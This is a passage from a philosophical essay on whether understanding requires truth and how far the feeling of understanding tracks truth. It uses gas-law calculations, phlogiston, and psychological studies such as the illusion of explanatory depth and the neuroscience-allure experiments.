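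Unlike Copernicus, modern scientists often use claims they know to be false. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), Elgin argues that a factive conception of understanding can't account for science's heavy use of idealisations. She calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods" and doesn't expect scientists to replace them with truths. In her view, they help people notice features of the world that a more accurate description would hide.

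De Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of science. Scientists have often gained understanding from theories that now look unrealistic or completely fictional. If understanding required truth, we would have to say that these theories gave them none. De Regt avoids this by treating understanding as the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the scientists who use it, but it doesn't have to be true. De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) defend the claim in the title of their paper, *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*.

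Phlogiston is a good test of this view. The chemists who explained burning as the release of phlogiston thought that rusting iron gives it off too, and that charcoal is rich in it. They could therefore correctly predict that heating a metal's rust-like residue with charcoal would turn it back into metal. They had found a real pattern, because rusting and burning are the same kind of process and charcoal can reverse it. Philip Kitcher, whose argument Hasok Chang examines in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, thinks that the theory at first fitted the observations about as well as Lavoisier's oxygen theory did, and failed only when new evidence appeared in the 1780s.

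These chemists plausibly understood something about combustion as a subject. But they would have said that a candle goes out in a sealed jar because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold, when in fact the flame has used up too much of the oxygen. Like the owner who blamed an arsonist, they did not understand why the candle goes out. De Regt's examples are therefore more convincing as cases of understanding a subject than of understanding why a particular thing happened.

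### One gas in two containers

Philosophers on both sides use the ideal gas law as an example. It relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its temperature T, and the amount of gas n, which chemists measure in moles:

PV = nRT

R is a constant. Nawar describes how to derive the law by thinking about a molecule of mass m that moves at speed v along a box of length L, bouncing between its walls.

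1. Each time it hits the end wall and bounces straight back, its momentum changes by 2mv.
2. It returns to that wall every 2L/v seconds, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L.
3. Dividing by the area of the wall turns the force into a pressure of mv²/V. Adding up the pressures from all the molecules, and using the fact that hotter molecules move faster, gives the law.

The derivation treats the molecules as points that take up no space and do not attract each other. Both assumptions are false. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals proposed a correction, which for one mole of gas is

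P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b allows for the space the molecules take up, and a for the attraction between them. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 and b about 0.0427, with pressure in bar and volume in litres. (One bar is roughly the pressure of the air at sea level.)

Suppose a 25-litre drum and a 0.1145-litre steel bottle each hold one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 50 °C. The last row of the table comes from standard reference data for the gas.

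| | Drum (25 litres) | Bottle (0.1145 litres) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal gas law** | 1.075 bar | 235 bar |
| **Van der Waals** | 1.071 bar | 96 bar |
| **Actual pressure** | 1.070 bar | 100 bar |

In the drum, the ideal gas law is wrong by less than half a percent. Someone who uses it there can explain that the pressure rises when the gas has less room because the molecules hit the walls more often. She can also answer new questions, such as what the pressure would be in a drum half the size. She would say that it doubles, and she would be wrong by less than 1 percent.

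For the bottle, she predicts more than twice the real pressure. She also gets the what-if questions wrong, expecting the pressure to halve in a bottle twice the size when it would fall by only about a quarter. She still understands that the gas presses on the bottle because its molecules hit the walls, but not why the pressure is 100 bar rather than 235. It is lower because the molecules attract each other. In van der Waals's formula, the space they take up would by itself raise the pressure to 374 bar, and their attraction lowers it by 278 bar.

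A correct prediction would not be enough either. If we squeeze the gas further, to about 62 millilitres, van der Waals's two corrections cancel and both formulas give 431 bar. Real carbon dioxide also reaches a point where the ideal gas law gives the right pressure, at a somewhat smaller volume. Her prediction there would be correct only because the two large effects she ignores happen to offset each other, and it would fail if someone changed the volume.

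Van der Waals's formula is also inaccurate, and Elgin counts it as another idealisation. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 40 °C in 70 millilitres, it gives a pressure of about 210 bar, when the actual pressure is about 100 bar.

### What the false assumptions do

Michael Strevens accepts that the ideal gas law helps people understand gases, but he thinks that what they understand is true. In the drum, the forces between molecules make almost no difference to how pressure depends on volume. In his view, setting them to zero is false but serves only as a vivid way of conveying the truth that they don't matter to that relationship.

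Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, go further. They argue that the falsehood adds nothing to understanding except convenience, because anyone with enough patience could get the same truth from a more accurate equation. For one mole of gas, it is

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

The term with B corrects for forces between pairs of molecules, the term with C for forces among three, and so on. For carbon dioxide at 50 °C, B is about −0.10 litres, so B/V is about −0.004 in the drum but −0.9 in the bottle. The equation therefore shows when the forces can be ignored, without requiring anyone to pretend they don't exist.

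One might object that most people would never work through this equation, so they need the falsehood in order to understand. Sullivan and Khalifa reply with a silly example in which people can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to the behaviour of gases only by pretending that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein from their community. The story leads them to a truth they would otherwise miss, but it seems to have no value as a contribution to knowledge. This is a good reply to anyone who values falsehoods simply because people need them, but it does not show that people could do without them.

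In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin claims that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealisations to understand patterns in fluid dynamics or population biology, so she would not accept that they are just conveniences for limited minds. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample, which can show a customer what jonquil yellow looks like even if its colour is slightly off. But the customer learns about jonquil yellow only because the sample is close to the right colour. The comparison supports the claim that a representation need not be accurate in every way, which Strevens can accept.

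Strevens's account works well for the drum. For the bottle, it correctly implies that the idealisation misleads, because the idealisation marks the attraction between molecules as irrelevant when it isn't. Even in the drum, whether attraction is relevant depends on what is being explained. It is irrelevant to why the pressure is about 1 bar rather than 2, but it is the main reason the pressure is 1.070 bar rather than 1.075. This may account for part of Strevens's disagreement with Angela Potochnik, who thinks that understanding is not factive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she wants to explain the behaviour of a particular gas in a container, while he wants to explain something more abstract, such as the fact that the gas expanded at all.

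Strevens's account has more trouble when nobody can separate the true parts of a model from the false ones, an objection Collin Rice raises in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*. The account requires a model to have an accurate part that explains the phenomenon and a distorted part that concerns only irrelevant details. But physicists who explain why water boils at a sharp temperature often treat the water as containing infinitely many molecules, and with any finite number the sharp change disappears from their mathematics. It is not obvious which part of that model is accurate.

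Rice still holds that understanding is factive. In a reply to Elgin, he argues that inaccurate models can give scientists true information about what is possible and what would happen under other conditions, and that their understanding consists in grasping this information. He applies the demand for truth to what people learn from a model as a whole.

### Accepting a law without believing it

A chemist who uses the ideal gas law can accept the assumption that molecules are points while believing that it is false. To accept an assumption is to take it as a premise for a particular purpose. Elgin herself distinguishes acceptance from belief, and recommends acceptance for felicitous falsehoods. Pritchard uses the distinction against her, since a chemist who only accepts the law as an idealisation need not have any false beliefs about gases. Someone who took the law to be literally true would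 seem to understand gases less well.

Nawar turns this last point into an argument. A person understands more when she learns that PV = nRT is only approximately right, and what she has learned is true. She can replace "molecules have no size" with "the size of molecules doesn't matter when the pressure is low", which is true and just as useful. Chemists often treat the ideal gas law as a law that holds in the limit as the pressure approaches zero.

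Elgin objects that adding such conditions can mislead readers. Her example is Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. The law holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction. If a textbook restricted it to those materials, readers would infer that it was no help with any others, though it is often close to right for them. Nawar replies that the author could add that the law is a good rule of thumb elsewhere. He also points out that the objection concerns what a listener infers from a speaker's words, not what the speaker understands.

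Nawar seems to have the stronger argument, and the gas example shows why the conditions matter. "Approximately, PV = nRT" is true of the drum but not of the bottle, where the law is wrong by 135 percent. A chemist who knows when to stop using the law understands more about gases than one who knows only the formula.

Accepting a claim as a useful fiction without believing it does not help with the cases of Copernicus, the phlogiston chemists, or the child in second grade, because they believed their central claims.

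### Better and worse understanding

A different reply to Elgin handles these cases by treating understanding as a matter of degree. Copernicus was right that the Earth is one of the planets and that they all go around the Sun. He was even nearly right that the Earth's orbit is a circle, because its distance from the Sun varies by only about 3 percent over the year. A defender of factivity can say that Copernicus understood the planets better than his predecessors because he had more of the important truths, and that Kepler understood them better still. Lewis Ross takes this approach in *The truth about better understanding?*, which uses a strictly factive theory to explain how understanding can improve.

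Wilkenfeld (2015) argues in *MUDdy understanding* that how well someone understands can be judged on two separate scales, accuracy and ability. A skilled phlogiston chemist might score higher on ability than a student who has just memorised the oxygen theory, but lower on accuracy. If Wilkenfeld is right, it may be impossible to say which of them understands combustion better overall.

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) develops a formal logic for such comparisons. The logic has a series of levels, each with a stricter standard than the last for understanding why the same thing is so. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it may meet a low standard but not the standard of a university seminar. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, and ideal understanding requires meeting the standard at every finite level.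 One person understands better than another when she meets a standard that the other doesn't.

Wei's system also gives vague explanations lower grades. For example, the explanation that either lightning or arson started a forest fire gets a lower grade than either explanation alone, because it doesn't identify the actual cause. Lowering the standard does not entirely remove the demand for truth. Level 1 corresponds to knowing why, and in the earlier logic that Wei builds on, people can know why something is so only if they know that it is so. But Wei leaves open what makes one explanation better than another, so the system does not settle the dispute between Elgin and her critics.

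If understanding comes in degrees, the child can have some understanding of evolution, because much of what she believes about it is true. This explanation works less well for the owner who blames an arsonist for an electrical fire. She may know that something set the house on fire, but she has no true beliefs about what it was that could count as a little understanding.

### What takes the place of truth

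Nobody in this debate thinks that a falsehood conveys understanding just because someone finds it satisfying. Elgin says that a person understands a topic through a network of commitments that is "grounded in fact", responds to evidence and lets the person draw nontrivial conclusions. She allows an individual claim in the network to be false, as long as the network as a whole is grounded in fact.

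The claim that Paris is warm in July because the Earth is then nearer the Sun does not pass this test. It conflicts with the measured distances and wrongly implies that Sydney is warm in July too. Calling it an idealisation would not defend it, because it replaces the real cause with a false one, whereas treating molecules as points leaves out something that hardly matters in the drum.

De Regt's test is whether scientists can use a theory successfully. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, he describes intelligible theories as ones that scientists have the skill to use fruitfully. He still counts correct explanations among the aims of science, according to a review of his book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The claim about distance also fails his test.

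Phlogiston theory passes de Regt's test for understanding for as long as chemists could use it to make good predictions. A defender of factivity would disagree, and say that the chemists understood only as much as they had right. The two sides would still agree about most of the questions the chemists could answer correctly.

Zagzebski requires only consistency and transparency for understanding. A deluded person might have both, though she adds that people understand things within shared practices that help them find and correct their mistakes. Grimm doubts that this is enough. Astrology is also a shared practice, and an astrologer who checks her work by astrology's standards may find nothing wrong with it.

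## What produces the feeling of understanding, and does it track truth?

An astrologer who finds nothing wrong with her work probably feels that she understands her clients. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that scientists rely on this same feeling more than they should. He says that people accept an explanation largely because it "feels right", and that two well-known biases help produce that feeling whether or not the explanation is true.

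### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout objects that philosophers, like scientists and everyone else, treat the satisfaction an explanation gives them as a cue that it is correct. He doesn't accuse them of claiming that a satisfying explanation must be correct, which few of them do. The American philosopher Charles Peirce compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout replies that alchemists surely had the same feeling about their mistaken theories.

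The feeling of understanding isn't sufficient for a good explanation, because people can have it when they are wrong, as Galen, Paracelsus and Ptolemy were. Galen, the Roman physician, blamed melancholy on an excess of black bile, and Trout imagines that this diagnosis greatly satisfied him. Paracelsus, a sixteenth-century alchemist, boasted that his universal medicine had cured leprosy and cancer. The astronomer Ptolemy was so sure that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe that he saw no point in asking why heavy things fall towards the centre.

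The feeling isn't necessary for understanding either. A passenger may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, and know that it applies to her plane's wings, but still have no sense of seeing why the plane flies. Trout also cites experiments in which people listened to words from several speakers over several days. They later recognised words faster and more accurately when the same speakers said them, although they hadn't noticed that they were learning the voices. Trout counts this as a form of understanding, but it is a less convincing example than the plane because recognising a voice doesn't answer a why-question.

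People also have the feeling of understanding about true theories. Copernicus wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives to putting the Sun at the centre, but Trout treats this as merely an interesting personal report. The physicist Jean Perrin wondered at the close agreement between several very different ways of measuring molecules, but that agreement would have been evidence for molecules even if he had felt nothing.

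Trout says the feeling of understanding can count in favour of an explanation only if it is positively correlated with accuracy. He denies that it is, and attributes the feeling to two biases.

One is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely they thought various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trip, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84 percent showed the bias.

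Anyone who explains an event is in a similar position, because they already know how it turned out. After a plane crash, investigators may find that the crew was tired, the weather was bad and someone misheard a radio message. Together these facts can make the crash seem inevitable, even though tired crews and bad weather are common and most flights with such problems land safely.

The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be wrong about once in a hundred answers. When people gave those odds, they were right only 73 percent of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85 to 90 percent.

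Trout suggests that this settled, confident feeling may lead people to stop looking for other explanations. He concludes that the feeling is a valid cue only when people already have an accurate theory, in which case the accuracy of their explanations comes from the theory rather than the feeling.

The figures about causes of death only partly support what Trout says. People were far too sure of themselves, but their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 73 percent to at least 85. Such a feeling is badly calibrated but still positively correlated with the truth. Trout picks his historical cases to show that the feeling can mislead, so they don't settle whether it tracks truth either. He says that people have had more counterfeit than genuine experiences of understanding, but he doesn't count them, and ordinary successes, such as correctly working out that a lamp went off because the bulb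 had burned out, aren't all recorded.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that Trout cites no studies about explanations in particular. Other psychologists have criticised the methods used in research on general overconfidence, and Ylikoski says Trout's argument is weakened if these critics are right. He thinks experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil provide better evidence.

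### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil tested how well people know the limits of their own understanding. Their first study had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but they got similar results with undergraduates. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the procedure was as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
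2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped sharply over the course of the study. Ylikoski reports that many of them were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this tendency to overestimate one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

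People judged their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), a study of the illusion in children, makes the same contrast for adults. General overconfidence doesn't explain this difference, so the illusion seems to be related to explanations.

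Keil suggests several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. They mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone looking at a zipper can work out much of its mechanism, and she may not notice how little of it she could describe without looking. People also rarely have to give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. And they have trouble testing themselves because they don't know in advance what a complete explanation would look like, whereas someone trying to name the capital of Peru knows at once whether she has produced a name.

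People may also mistake understanding what happens for understanding how it happens. A driver who knows that the brakes stop the car, and perhaps that pads press on a disc, may assume that she also understands how the pedal moves the pads. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who watch physics lessons online similarly follow what happens and assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it.

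Part of the drop may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry the sound. A participant who says she understands a can opener well may at first be thinking of how to use one. If so, her first rating was a fair judgment of how well she can use a can opener, not of how well she understands its mechanism.

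When people try to explain something and then rate their understanding of it lower, the drop may not just reflect gaps they discovered in what they know about it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. For example, after trying to explain a zipper, they gave lower ratings to their understanding of how snow forms. Thinking about zippers can't have revealed gaps in their knowledge of snow, so perhaps failing at one explanation makes people more modest about what they can explain in general.

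Either way, people's first ratings were a poor guide to what they could explain. But Rozenblit and Keil mainly compared how people rated themselves before and after trying to explain something. That comparison doesn't show how people react when someone else answers their question, or whether good answers satisfy them more than bad ones.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people short descriptions of 18 psychological phenomena, each with a good or bad explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. One phenomenon was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know,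 which just repeats the finding.

Some participants read versions with an extra claim that brain scans had linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe involved in self-knowledge. This adds nothing to either explanation, because it says only where in the brain something happens. The 81 novices in the study gave these average ratings:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
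| **Good explanation** | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| **Bad explanation** | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant sentence about neuroscience made little difference to ratings of the good explanations but moved the bad ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. It had a similar effect on 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course. Forty-eight neuroscience experts did not rate the bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience, and they found the good ones less satisfying with it.

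In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered version online with 430 people of different education levels, who gave 1,624 ratings. Good explanations did not score much higher than bad ones, averaging 0.89 and 0.20 on the same scale. Adding neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise.

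The statistical model that Väth and colleagues fitted makes it possible to compare the two effects. A good explanation had about twice the odds of a higher rating that a bad one had. Adding neuroscience multiplied the odds by about 2.7 for people without a high school diploma, which is more than the difference between a good explanation and a bad one. It made almost no difference for people with a science degree. For postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields, it cut the odds by about 40 percent. (These figures are rough, because the model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one level of education to the next.)

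Väth and colleagues also report ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen, who had judged the curse-of-knowledge explanations in class since 2008. On a scale from −2 to +2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad one averaged about zero in both versions. This pattern emerged only after about 400 students had participated, and results varied a lot from year to year. Väth and colleagues take this as a warning against drawing conclusions from small samples, which would also apply to some of the groups in the original study.

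People also find longer explanations more satisfying, and adding a sentence about the brain makes an explanation longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested 322 people and found that length and neuroscience independently raised satisfaction. In a second study, 255 people compared good and bad explanations directly. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience, as *Idea Technology and Ideology* notes in describing this kind of comparison.

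Pictures of brains seem to persuade people much less than words about brains do. An earlier study found that a brain image made a scientific article more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, they found that the picture had little or no influence.

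A meta-analysis of 60 experiments on non-experts, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that adding neuroscience to explanations had a mild overall effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In experiments where each person saw only one version, the effect was 0.28 standard deviations on ratings of satisfaction, quality and felt understanding, but only 0.09 on whether people were convinced. So irrelevant neuroscience can make people feel they understand an explanation better without making them much more likely to believe it.

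The bad explanations in these studies were circular, not false. Someone who accepts that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's learns nothing false about the curse of knowledge, but doesn't learn why it happens. The experiments therefore show that people can be satisfied without getting the information they asked for, but they don't directly test how often people are satisfied with falsehoods.

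Leong and McKenzie (2020), in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, interpret the results more charitably. They propose that readers assume the brain must be relevant, since otherwise the writer would not have mentioned it. This assumption is sensible in ordinary conversation, but it fails in the experiments because the researchers deliberately added useless information.

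### Empty reasons and other attractions

A 1978 experiment seems to show that people will accept almost any reason that begins with "because". Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, told others "because I'm in a rush," and told the rest "because I have to make copies," which is true of anyone using a copier.

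| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| **Large favour** | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a small request without thinking about its content, but think harder when more is at stake.

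The experiment is weak evidence about explanation. It measured whether people stepped aside, not whether they felt they understood anything, and someone might let a stranger go first out of politeness. The groups were also small, with only 15 people hearing the small request without a reason and 15 hearing it with the empty one, so the difference between 60 and 93 percent comes to five people. In 1985 Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment with different reasons and found that people paid attention to the reason even when the favour was small. They were less willing to help someone who simply didn't want to wait.

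Studies that ask people about explanations give better evidence that empty ones can satisfy them. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer an explanation when it includes an uninformative label for the thing it explains. Such a label resembles the "dormitive virtue" in the old joke about opium, though Lewis found a little information even in that. Leong and McKenzie similarly argue that people may infer an underlying cause from a name.

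In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed people one of two short videos of an instructor explaining why calico cats are almost always female. The instructor gave the same information in both. In one, she spoke fluently and looked at the camera, and in the other she slumped, read from notes and spoke haltingly. People who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but they did not remember significantly more.

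But an explanation can be more satisfying even when it is harder to understand. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 people and identifies cases in which jargon has both effects. For example, some listeners might find it satisfying to hear that Paris is warm in July because of "the obliquity of the ecliptic", even if they find the phrase hard to understand.

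Simplicity is also an imperfect guide to whether an explanation is true. In 2007 Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose sick aliens who had two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or the alien could have two diseases that caused one symptom each. Many people chose the single disease even when the disease rates they were given made two diseases more likely.

Suppose, for example, that the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000 and each of the other two affects 1 in 20. If the two common diseases are independent, 1 alien in 400 has both, so the two-disease explanation is two and a half times as likely as the simpler one.

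*The Flatland Fallacy* warns that simple explanations can make people, including psychologists, feel that they understand complex things. Yet *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that mention more causes. It adds that they like explanations that appeal to a purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none. No single feature seems to produce the feeling of understanding in every case.

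People are also more easily satisfied by explanations that fit what they already believe. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had participants read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the result agreed with their views, but criticized the same study when it didn't. Preferring answers that fit one's beliefs can help, but only if those beliefs are accurate. For example, knowing that Sydney has winter in July helps people reject the false explanation that seasons are caused by the Earth's changing distance from the Sun.

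### In defence of the feeling

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the pleasure of explanation exists to make people look for explanations. In *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998) she compares it to sexual pleasure. People don't usually have sex to reproduce, and most sex does not produce a child, but over evolutionary time the pleasure has led to many children. Similarly, the pleasure of finding an explanation, and the discomfort of lacking one, push children to explore and to build theories about the world. Accurate theories are useful, and Gopnik argues that the drive evolved because it tends to produce them.

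If Gopnik is right, we should expect the errors Trout lists, because a reward can be useful without being reliable every time. She accepts that people can get the pleasure from a bad explanation, just as they can have sex without reproducing. But her argument supports the feeling as a motive for inquiry, and only indirectly as evidence. Alchemists were also strongly motivated, and many of their explanations were wrong. Knowing that the feeling has been useful over evolutionary time doesn't help someone decide whether to trust it about a particular explanation, such as one for the cause of melancholy.

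Grimm defends the sense of understanding more directly in a 2009 chapter on its reliability. He suggests that an explanation feels right when it fits a person's general picture of how the world works. The feeling can be reliable if that picture is mostly accurate. Logical reasoning is reliable in a similar way, since it leads from true premises to true conclusions but can lead from false premises to true or false ones.

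Grimm's view accounts well for cases where the feeling is accurate and cases where it misleads. Most adults have a fairly accurate picture of doors, cups and lamps, and their sense of why a cup fell off a table is usually right. Galen's picture of the body was badly wrong, so a diagnosis that fitted it could feel right and be false. Grimm's view is also consistent with the neuroscience studies, in which experts were harder to impress. It is fairly close to Trout's conclusion that the feeling is a valid cue when people have an accurate theory. Grimm and Trout disagree about whether the feeling then contributes anything. Grimm has a point, because people can rarely state the whole picture they are relying on. A mechanic's feeling that a diagnosis is wrong may come from hundreds of engines that she could not list.

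In 2009 de Regt replied that Trout had confused the feeling of understanding with the understanding of a theory, which is the ability to use it. Scientists need this ability. To explain why a particular gas exerts a particular pressure, a chemist has to choose an approximation and decide what to ignore, and she can't make those decisions just by following a formula. The biases that Trout describes affect how confident the chemist feels, but they don't show that the skill is unimportant.

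De Regt's reply defends scientific understanding, but he agrees that the feeling of understanding is an unreliable guide. Trout himself writes that understanding must consist in something other than a subjective sense, and he distinguishes counterfeit understanding from the genuine kind. De Regt therefore corrects any impression that Trout rejects understanding altogether, but he doesn't answer Trout's main charge.

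In *Motivated to learn* (2022), Emily Liquin and Lombrozo tested whether people learn more from explanations that satisfy them, as they should if satisfaction exists to guide them towards useful knowledge. Across several studies, people who found an explanation satisfying also thought they had learned more from it. But multiple-choice and free-recall tests gave only tenuous evidence of a connection between satisfaction and actual learning. People seem to be satisfied by the impression that they have learned something. The tests measured how well people picked up what an explanation said, and someone can remember a false explanation correctly without learning why something happened.

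### Scientists are not immune

Trout and Ylikoski both think scientists can be as mistaken as anyone about what they understand. Ylikoski defines understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions correctly, and he treats the feeling of understanding as a fallible sign of that ability. He gives several reasons to expect scientists to overrate their understanding. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion at the end of a paper. The participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments could compare themselves with an expert, but a scientist working on an open question has no correct answer to check against. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other fields, whose understanding they can't judge and who have reasons to exaggerate it.

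Ylikoski then lists seven ways in which the illusion might arise, and admits that they are somewhat speculative. Scientists may

- assume that they understand whatever doesn't puzzle them;
- collect facts about an event's causes without asking which question those facts answer;
- use "explanatory power" for several different things, such as accuracy and ease of use;
- leave unclear exactly what they are explaining, or which part of a theory explains it;
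- mistake a restatement of the thing to be explained for its explanation;
- take strong evidence for a hypothesis as a sign that it explains a lot;
- confuse understanding a theory with understanding the world.

Anyone impressed by de Regt's account risks mistaking skill with a theory or model for understanding of the thing it describes. A student who spends years mastering a mathematical model of the economy has achieved something real, but she may easily conclude that she understands the economy when she understands only the model. Chemists who were skilled in phlogiston theory could have made the same mistake.

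Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, think that successful prediction makes the problem worse, because people take it to show that they know the cause. They give an example involving Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s had to say which of three results with dice was the most likely:

- at least one six from 6 dice;
- at least two sixes from 12 dice;
- at least three sixes from 18 dice.

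Newton correctly calculated that the first was the most likely. The chance of no sixes from 6 dice is (5/6)⁶, or 33.5 percent, so the chance of at least one is 66.5 percent. The chance of at least two sixes from 12 dice is 61.9 percent, and the chance of at least three from 18 dice is 59.7 percent.

But Newton also explained the result in words. He argued that a player who needs one six wins whenever he throws a six, while a player who needs two may throw a six and still win nothing. This sounds convincing, but the same argument would apply to four-sided dice, where it gives the wrong answer. Each number on those dice has a 1 in 4 chance, so a player who needs at least one four from 6 dice wins 82.2 percent of the time, while a player who needs at least two fours from 12 dice wins 84.2 percent of the time.

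A reader who accepted Newton's explanation would have had a correct answer, a correct calculation and probably a feeling of understanding. They would have discovered the mistake only by asking a new question. Shiffrin and colleagues make the more general point that a model can predict well even when its inventor doesn't understand how it works.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that scientists generally suffer from illusions just because their explanations are incomplete. Every causal explanation leaves something out, and a scientist who treats hers as provisional knows this. Heck also sees formal models as a remedy, because they help researchers find where their understanding fails. This is compatible with the story about Newton, whose calculation was right even though his informal explanation was wrong. A formal model can expose a mistake if someone uses it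 to check the explanation, but a good prediction can also persuade everyone that no check is needed, so the mistake stays hidden.

Ylikoski also recommends making explanations more explicit. He doesn't agree with Hempel and Oppenheim that an explanation has to be a deductive argument, but he thinks rewriting one as an argument can reveal its unstated assumptions. Stating the foil, the alternative that a why-question leaves unstated, can help too. Both exercises make a scientist rely less on whether the explanation feels right. Neither will catch every mistake, since a circular explanation can be a valid argument.

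In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) is more optimistic about what people can achieve despite these limits. Lay understanding is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and scientists' understanding may not be so different. Yet science works, and Keil attributes this to scientists learning to use what other people understand. On this view, a biologist doesn't need to understand the optics of her microscope, as long as someone does and she has good reason to trust the instrument.

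### A signal to stop asking

No one can investigate everything, and Keil has suggested, according to Ylikoski, that the feeling of understanding is useful because it signals when people know enough to act. A cyclist who learns that the chain has come off can put it back without studying the strength of steel. A rough signal that spares her unnecessary study may be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong.

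In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen agrees that people treat a sense of clarity as a sign that they have thought about something enough, and argues that this leaves them open to manipulation. Real understanding makes it easier to classify new cases, see connections and explain things to others. Someone who wants people to accept a false system can therefore design it to give them the same sense of ease.

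Conspiracy theories are one of Nguyen's main examples. Suppose a man believes that a secret group controls the news. He can explain why one newspaper reported a scandal (the group wanted a distraction) and why another ignored it (the group suppressed it). He can fit every event into the theory, and he gets better at this with practice. Nguyen argues that the inventor of such a theory has an advantage over an honest explainer, because the inventor can choose whatever is most satisfying and doesn't have to get anything right.

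Nguyen also applies the argument to simple numerical measures. A university ranking lets people compare colleges quickly and defend their choices to others. It may seem to make education clearer when it has only left out whatever is hard to count. This can happen even if the person who compiled the ranking didn't mean to deceive anyone.

Liquin and Lombrozo found that people who were more satisfied with an explanation were also more curious about related questions, which complicates the idea that satisfaction simply ends inquiry. Both findings can be right, because a satisfying explanation may raise further questions while keeping people from questioning the explanation itself. For example, a conspiracy theorist may keep wondering what the secret group did next without ever asking whether the group exists.

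### How often satisfying answers are true

Trout and Grimm can be partly reconciled by asking about particular settings. Let b be the share of answers in some setting that are true, t the chance that a true answer satisfies the listener, and f the chance that a false one does. The share of satisfying answers that are true is then

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

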